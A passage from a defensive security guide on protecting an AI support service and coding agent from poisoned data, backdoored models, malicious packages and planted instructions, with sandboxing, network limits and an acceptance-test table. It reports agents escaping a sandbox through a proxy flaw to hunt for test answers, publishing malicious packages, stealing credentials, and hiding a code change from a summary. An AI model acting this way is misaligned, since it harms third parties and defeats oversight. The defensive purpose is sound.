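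When the service gives a suspicious answer, the company should ask the same question several times with the retrieval store and memory switched off. If the problem disappears, the cause is probably a stored document, and the company can delete it along with any notes the agent made from it. If the problem remains, the cause may be in the weights. The company should investigate before the next round of fine-tuning, because training on the bad answers would teach the model the behaviour that a poisoned document had caused.

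### Checking the data before training

A dataset's maker can publish a hash of every file so that anyone who downloads the files later can discard those that have changed. After Carlini and colleagues recommended this, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes. The check rejects any image that an attacker swapped after the maker listed it, but it also rejects images that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but enforcing the hashes would have discarded 62% of those.

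Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets included them, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check the hashes. Like a signature, a hash also can't show that a page was clean when the dataset's maker listed it.

Dataset makers can reduce poisoning from sites that anyone can edit by waiting before they use a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors revert 50% of malicious Wikipedia edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding a snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would remove most vandalism. Subtle changes that look correct to a human editor would remain.

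Source records, such as the AIBOM's dataset fields, let a company treat risky sources differently, though they don't detect poisoned data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing two copies of a page to find recently added text. They didn't test how well these measures work.

Ordinary quality filters are less useful against poisoning than their removal rates suggest. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, they removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments that had survived text extraction. But they also removed 92.8% of the pages with natural comments, so they were mostly rejecting low-quality pages, poisoned or not. Having a model rewrite the training text, which some developers do to improve its quality, worked better against unnatural material such as gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted false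 claims survived.

A filter that misses some poison can still make an attack harder. If an attack needs 250 documents in the final dataset, the attacker must plant about 5,000 when the filter catches 95% of them, and about 25,000 when it catches 99%. Planting more documents costs more money and makes the campaign easier to notice. Hu and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic in arguing that a filter would need to catch nearly all poison because a small amount is enough and poison written as ordinary prose is hard to detect. However, nobody can measure a filter's success against poison they don't know about.

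### Searching the weights for a trigger

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded work on this for several years through its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, but the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the harmful behaviour. It needs much more computing power and was arguably the programme's most successful method.

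Neither approach is conclusive for language models. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for them because there are too many possible inputs to search. It also found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that narrows its search for triggers to text the model has memorized. The scanner gives the model only the markers that open a turn in its chat format and collects the output. Backdoored models often reproduce fragments of the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases and tests how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt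 and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models that had learned to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies between answers. The scanner needs a model's weights, so the company could use it on assist-7b but not on a supplier's hosted model.

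A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote unprompted, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The paper's own method ranked this text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers, so a person reviewing the list would have had only a clue to the backdoor.

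Other researchers monitor the model's internal activity as it runs. In experiments described in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even without training on the trigger. They scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably they rank harmful cases above harmless ones. The paper also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier.

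A method that recognises a trigger may also fail to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't always control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, whereas a company examining a downloaded model would not.

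### Testing what the model does

Standard tests do little to detect a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On clean command-line tasks, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

A test can find a backdoor only if it includes the trigger, or something close to it. The company can't guess a trigger that is a random string, but it can test conditions an attacker might expect at that company. It can put its own name, product names, domains and typical file paths into test prompts, and run the tests with several system dates. The date tests would expose an agent like the one in *SilentCall* if the testers check its tool calls as well as its final answer. Each prompt needs repeated runs, since a backdoor may appear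 in only a few of them.

Malicious links are easier to test for because the harmful part is visible in the output. But when Chen and colleagues tried several general safety filters on their set of difficult requests, the filters still missed malicious links.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | Flagged between 0% and 0.7% of malicious code, depending on the model that wrote it |
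| OpenAI's moderation service | Flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs |
| Llama Guard 3 | Flagged 291 of 3,452 (8.4%) |
| GPT-4o with web search and an instruction to check every link | Reduced malicious answers from 50.0% to 29.4% |

The filters look for offensive or dangerous content, and a program containing a malicious link looks like any other program. Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every link and looking it up in databases of known scams. They used the same kind of databases to decide which links were malicious, so they couldn't measure how many malicious links this check would miss. It would miss some, because the models produced at least 62 scam domains that were absent from a major database until the researchers reported them.

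### Retraining a suspicious model

More training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a model backdoored to switch languages after a trigger, the attack's success rate slowly fell. How much it fell depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples, and they had too few cases to explain why.

Hu and colleagues put their backdoored agents through three further stages of clean training. With the company name as the trigger, attacks on the largest model succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Defenders therefore can't rely on clean training to remove a backdoor, even when it covers the same kind of task. Methods designed for removal do better in some tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions one that trains a model to behave well while its internal activity is disturbed,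 and it doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be sure nothing remains.

Starting again from a clean model avoids this uncertainty. If the poison was in the support service's own fine-tuning set, the company can remove the bad examples and fine-tune the original assist-7b again. If assist-7b itself was poisoned, the company has to switch to another base model and should choose one that doesn't descend from the same source.

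### What the support service should do

For its fine-tuning set, the company should collect each web page twice, at least a week apart, and leave out comments and any passage that appeared between the two collections until someone has read it. It should then save and hash the approved copy and train only on that copy. The company should limit each outside site to a fixed number of examples, not a percentage of the set, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. No study gives a safe number, so the limit should be as low as the task allows.

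A short script can also list unusual words that nearly always appear with the same kind of answer. It would have found the 100 questions about Larkspur, but it would probably miss poison like that in *TrojanPuzzle*, which never contains the complete harmful answer.

For assist-7b, the company can run a trigger scanner and the tests that use its own names, paths and dates. A warning is a good reason to choose another model, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, so the publisher's reputation and the model's documented origins still matter. If two models do the job equally well, the company should choose the one whose publisher discloses more about its training data.

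Only staff should be able to add documents to the retrieval store, and solved tickets should go in only after someone has reviewed the answer. The company should record each document's source and date so that it can quickly remove everything that came from a compromised site.

The most effective single check is a script that removes any link in the customer-support service's answers that doesn't lead to the company's own domains or a short list of approved ones. This is practical because the service rarely needs to send people to unfamiliar websites. The check works whether the link came from poisoned training data, a retrieved document or a model's mistake, even if nobody has reported the address. The coding agent needs more freedom, but the company can apply the same rule to new addresses in the agent's code and have a developer confirm each one before the code runs.

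## Limiting the damage of a missed attack and cleaning up after it

The company can limit other kinds of harm by restricting what its agents, packages and models can access, much as it blocks unapproved links. These restrictions help no matter which of them turns out to be malicious.

| Control | Attacks it helps contain | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Malicious packages, skills, setup scripts and model files | Files that a developer later opens outside the isolated machine | Setup work for each new tool |
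| Outbound network limits | Theft of data, and scripts fetched from outside | Data sent through a permitted service | Some useful tasks fail |
| Short-lived credentials | Theft of keys by packages, extensions and model files | Keys that the thief uses at once | A service that issues credentials |
| Approved registries | Lookalike names, wrong registries and hijacked new versions | A malicious package that someone approved | Delays, and another server to maintain |
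| Human approval | Rare actions with serious consequences | Dangerous commands among many routine ones | Interruptions |

These controls limit the damage a backdoored model can do if it runs an agent, but they don't correct the model's wrong answers.

### Isolation

A sandbox gives a program a restricted view of the machine it runs on. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), sandboxing an agent means that each tool can access only certain files and part of the network, and gets no credentials unless someone grants them. The paper warns that a sandbox works only if it covers everything the agent can affect. The agent IronClaw, for example, sandboxes the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through a tool server. The support service's coding agent, its skills and helpdesk-search should therefore all run in one virtual machine, a simulated computer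 with its own files. The virtual machine should contain nothing from the developer's laptop except the project.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested how well several designs contain a coding agent that an attacker already controls. The allowlist in the table permits only certain commands, file paths and internet hosts. The full design sends the agent's requests through a broker, a separate program that allows or denies each one, and stops the agent from bypassing the broker.

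| Protection | Attacks blocked, of 74 | Sent to a person | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Allowlist | 8 | 0 | 66 |
| Command sandbox | 18 | 0 | 56 |
| Full design | 58 | 14 | 2 |

The command sandbox confined only the commands that the agent started, and programs inside it could still read any file on the machine. In eight attacks, the agent planted a harmful file that the developer later ran outside the sandbox, and all eight worked. This is another reason to review agent settings and setup scripts, as described earlier. The researchers chose the attacks and built the best-performing design, so another product may do worse.

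Isolation adds little computing time. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports less than 30% overhead on most queries for IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party components. Another system, DeltaBox, returns an agent to an earlier state within a few milliseconds. This restores damaged files but can't undo the leak of a password that has already left the machine.

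The main burden of sandboxing is staff time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure every new capability. If that takes too long, developers will be tempted to run the agent outside the sandbox.

### Outbound network limits

Many of the attacks described earlier had to send or fetch data over a network. The Nx malware uploaded stolen passwords, and 0DIN's setup script fetched its command from outside. If the agent's machine can contact only a short list of addresses, many of these attacks fail even when nobody recognises the malware.

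The network has to enforce the list, because an agent can change its own settings. Developers often set an environment variable to direct a program's traffic to a proxy, a server that forwards permitted requests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, points out that a model can see and unset this variable. The system blocks direct traffic at the network layer instead. *Permission Denied* (2026) uses a firewall rule that also covers any program the agent starts. Its strict policy still permits 205 domains, so a usable list for a coding agent may be long.

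Malware can also send stolen data to a permitted address. The Nx malware uploaded data to public GitHub repositories, and a rule that allows all of GitHub would have let the upload through. The company can reduce this risk by giving the agent an account that can write only to the company's own repositories and by blocking other GitHub logins from the virtual machine.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured, on a small scale, how much sandboxing interferes with useful work. The agent had useful tasks, such as uploading a status report, but also encountered planted instructions meant to make it leak secrets. Under strict sandboxing no attack did any harm, but useful tasks succeeded in only 6 of 8 cases in one set and 12 of 24 in another. When a program outside the sandbox forwarded approved requests, the uploads worked again, but secrets got out too. The tests used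 one model and few tasks, so the exact rates won't apply elsewhere, but the same conflict between preventing leaks and allowing useful work will arise wherever an agent has to write to an outside service.

### Short-lived credentials

A stolen credential that expires after 15 minutes is useless a week later. Short-lived credentials would probably have prevented the malicious Cline release, because the attacker used the publishing token at least about two weeks after it was apparently stolen.

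Making credentials expire doesn't help if malware uses them immediately, or stays on the machine and collects each new one. The company also has to limit what each credential can do, as it did by giving db-migrate a password for the test database only. The support service should have its own key for each AI supplier, separate from the coding agent's and with its own spending limit. The company can then cancel one key without stopping everything else.

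Short-lived credentials require a service that issues them, and builds stop when that service fails. Some suppliers offer only long-lived keys, in which case a program outside the agent's virtual machine can hold the key and add it to permitted requests, so the agent never has a copy. The case for short-lived credentials rests on incidents such as Cline's, so it is hard to say how much damage these credentials prevent on average.

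### Approved registries and the package proxy

An approved registry is usually a proxy that the company runs between its machines and public registries such as PyPI. The proxy keeps copies of packages and can refuse any that haven't passed the pre-install check or are still in their waiting period. If the agent's machine can't reach any other registry, the agent can't install packages from one named in a README. *Arctic-SWE*'s sandboxes work this way, and their proxy also checks which sandbox each request comes from.

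The proxy itself can be the weak point. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. The environment allowed network access only to a proxy for installing packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's answers.

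OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such actions, and their task in the test was to find and exploit flaws. An ordinary coding agent is much less likely to attack its own proxy, but a malicious package on its machine could try the same attack.

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, identifies the proxy as JFrog's Artifactory and says the release notes for one version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. A dependency scan of the support service wouldn't show any of them, because the service's manifest doesn't list the proxy. The company should add the proxy to its inventory and patch it as urgently as an internet-facing server. It should also run the proxy on a separate part of the network, where it can contact the public registries but not the company's other systems.

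### Human approval

People are poor at spotting a dangerous command among many routine ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

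Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points between auto mode and the testers is unlikely to disappear under fairer conditions.

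In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any such check would recognise a malicious package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of running its tests. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

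In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so this result is mostly evidence about the models rather than auto mode.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejected plans probably had problems with the program's design rather than its safety, but the rejections show that users read the plans. The company should keep human approval for lockfile changes, releases, new access rights and new outside addresses, and use fixed rules for routine commands.

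The results in *Names Are Not Objects* also depend on how well people review what they are asked to approve. The full design sent 14 attacks to a person for approval. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of them, about 12 would go ahead, and successful attacks would rise from 2 to about 14.

### Enforcing the rules outside the agent

NVIDIA (2026) launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI companies had reported that agents reached systems they should not have been able to access. NVIDIA argues that agents need independent security controls. It compares agents to web pages, which became safer when browsers isolated each page and stopped trusting its code.

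The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is an open-source sandbox that, according to NVIDIA, denies access by default and enforces its rules outside the agent's process, where the model's output can't influence them. Sentry monitors the agent from separate hardware and can also block its actions. In NVIDIA's larger systems, that hardware is on the only route between the agent's machine and the model, so an attacker who takes over the machine can't simply switch Sentry off. The tests in *Names Are Not Objects* support putting controls where an attacker can't bypass them. In those tests, a broker without additional confinement stopped none of the ten attacks that went around it.

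Vuksan (2026), in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, agrees that enforcement belongs outside the agent but thinks this leaves a gap, because a policy can let an agent install a package without anyone knowing what it contains. He wants companies to inspect every package, model file and archive before an agent uses it. His firm, ReversingLabs, sells such inspection and is a partner in NVIDIA's platform. Vuksan and NVIDIA differ mainly in emphasis, since NVIDIA's security chief also tells teams to verify the source and integrity of what their agents use.

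LiteLLM is a model-routing library, so it needs access keys and a network connection, and a sensible policy would have allowed both. Inspection might have found the malware before installation, although even good detectors miss some malicious packages. A rule that let the support service contact only its own AI suppliers would have blocked an upload of the keys to any other address, even if nobody had recognised the malware.

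If the company can't set up outbound limits and inspection at the same time, outbound limits are the better place to start. But inspection is more likely to catch a harmful action that looks like the program's normal work, as the one in postmark-mcp did.

Vuksan also cautions that Sentry depends on particular NVIDIA hardware. The support-service company can apply the same principle without that hardware by running the agent in a virtual machine and keeping the firewall, the registry proxy and the long-lived keys outside it.

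### Harmful packages published by agents

Outbound limits also protect other people from a company's own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the prompt stated that Claude Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, which it took to be part of the simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get into more of that company's systems. Researchers have also attributed more than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems, the Ruby language's registry, in May 2026 to OpenAI agents. According to Vuksan, RubyGems removed over 500 of the packages as malicious. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent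 Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, reports that the uploads forced the registry to suspend new sign-ups for several days. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said the agents used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information" (Reuters, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026). That doesn't account for the attempts to steal access keys that the researchers also reported. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, says it is unclear whether those attempts succeeded. A company that might install such a package needs the same defences whether a person or an agent published it.

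### Cleaning up by type of attack

When someone reports an attack, the company searches its inventory and saved build records for the affected item. It disconnects the machines that used the item and copies their disks so investigators can still see what happened. The remaining steps depend on what kind of item it was.

An OSV advisory (2026) describes anthropickit, a PyPI package that tries to steal login keys and secret environment variables during installation. After such an attack, a company should use a clean machine to replace every secret the affected machine could read, then confirm that the old secrets no longer work.

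The company should also rebuild the software environment from an approved lockfile instead of just uninstalling the package. OSV's advisory for hijacked versions of openai-mcp lists destructive actions and the abuse of a Python start-up file, which can run code whenever Python starts, even if no program uses the package. If the package ran in the build pipeline, an attacker may have altered anything the pipeline produced afterwards. In that case, the company has to rebuild those releases and tell customers which versions to replace.

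Altered agent files can outlast the package or repository they came from, as in the Miasma case. Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA Red Team Exposes AI Coding Agent Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex* describes a demonstration in which a dependency wrote an AGENTS.md file. When a developer asked Codex to change a greeting, the agent also added a five-minute delay to the program and did not mention the delay in its summary.

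The team should compare all rules files, agent settings, editor tasks and skills with their approved copies, including those in personal folders. It should do this without opening the project in an editor or starting the agent, because either could run the attacker's command again. Someone then has to review the code the agent wrote while the altered files were in place. If the attack came through a document or an issue, the team should also delete any notes the agent saved from it.

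If a machine loaded a malicious model file, the company should treat the whole machine as compromised. Vuksan describes models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Deleting the model doesn't undo what those commands did. The team rebuilds the machine from a clean image, replaces its secrets and checks the logs for connections from the compromised machine to other systems. The team also removes the model file from download caches, container images and backups, where another machine might load it.

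While the company replaces or retrains a poisoned model, the support service can send its requests to another supplier's model. The team should search for past answers that show the harmful behaviour, warn the customers who received them, and remove those answers from the retrieval store and future training data. It usually doesn't need to replace secrets, unless the model could use tools with access to them.

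### An acceptance test for the support service

The company should test its controls before relying on them. In the incident with the PyPI package, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew the internet connection was open, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route beforehand would have helped. *Permission Denied* runs such a check before each agent starts. Some probes attempt a forbidden operation, some try to get around the block, and others confirm that permitted work still succeeds.

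The support-service company can run a similar test on a copy of its system with fake access keys and no customer data. Each planted sample is harmless and only leaves a trace, such as a file named TEST-RAN or a request to a server the company owns.

| Attack class | Harmless sample | Control expected to catch it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerable package | A test lockfile with an old version that has an advisory | Dependency scanner | The build stops before installation and the report names the package |
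| Invented or lookalike name | A request to install an empty package with a lookalike name | Pre-install check | The package isn't installed |
| Wrong registry | A requirements file that names the company's test registry | Approved registry and network limit | The test registry receives no request |
| Hijacked new version | An update to a test package, published that day | Waiting period | The lockfile keeps the older version |
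| Instructions in a repository | A README that asks the agent to create TEST-RAN in the developer's home folder | Isolation | The file doesn't appear on the laptop |
| Settings that run commands | A proposed change with a start-up command that prints one line | Review of agent files | Nobody can merge the change without a second person's approval |
| Changed skill or tool server | One altered sentence in a skill and one in a tool description | Hash comparison | The agent can't use either until someone has reviewed it |
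| Instructions in an issue | An issue that asks for a label that isn't on the list | The script that applies labels | The script rejects the label and no command runs |
| Malicious model file | A harmless pickle file in place of the safetensors file | Loader settings | The service refuses to load the file |
| Poisoned training data | Twenty examples about an invented product in a proposed training set | Data review | The reviewer finds and removes all twenty |
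| Backdoored model | A test model that adds a link to an unapproved company domain after an invented word | Link filter | The customer's answer doesn't contain the link |
| Poisoned retrieval document | A test page that someone tries to add from a customer account | Access rights | The retrieval store rejects the page |
| Theft of secrets | A script that tries to send a fake key to the company's test server | Outbound network limit | The server receives nothing and the security team gets an alert |
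| Dangerous command | An approval prompt that displays a dangerous command but would run a harmless one | Human approval | The reviewer refuses it |

A test passes only if the expected control stops the sample. If the coding agent refuses to follow a suspicious README, the isolation is still untested, and another model might comply. The company should also attempt the forbidden action from a script inside the virtual machine.

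Each sample needs a permitted counterpart. The agent should still be able to install an approved package, upload a build report and load the real model. Without these counterparts, a system with no network connection would pass most of the test, and developers would soon find a way around it.

One run is usually enough for a fixed rule, such as a firewall setting, as long as nobody changes the configuration. Checks that depend on a model or a person need repeated runs, because their decisions vary. Even after thirty passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and after ten passes it could be about 26%. For human approval, the company should spread the prompts over several reviewers and include some late in long sessions, when people are least attentive.

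The backdoor sample tests only whether the filter removes a bad link. A pass doesn't show that the company could discover a backdoor, or that the filter would stop a backdoor that produced promises of refunds instead.

The company should repeat the relevant samples after any major change to the harness, the model, the registry proxy or the firewall. Once a year it can also rehearse the clean-up by announcing that someone has stolen one of the fake keys. The team passes if it can list every machine and build that had access to the key, issue a new one and show that the old one no longer works, all within a time limit set beforehand.
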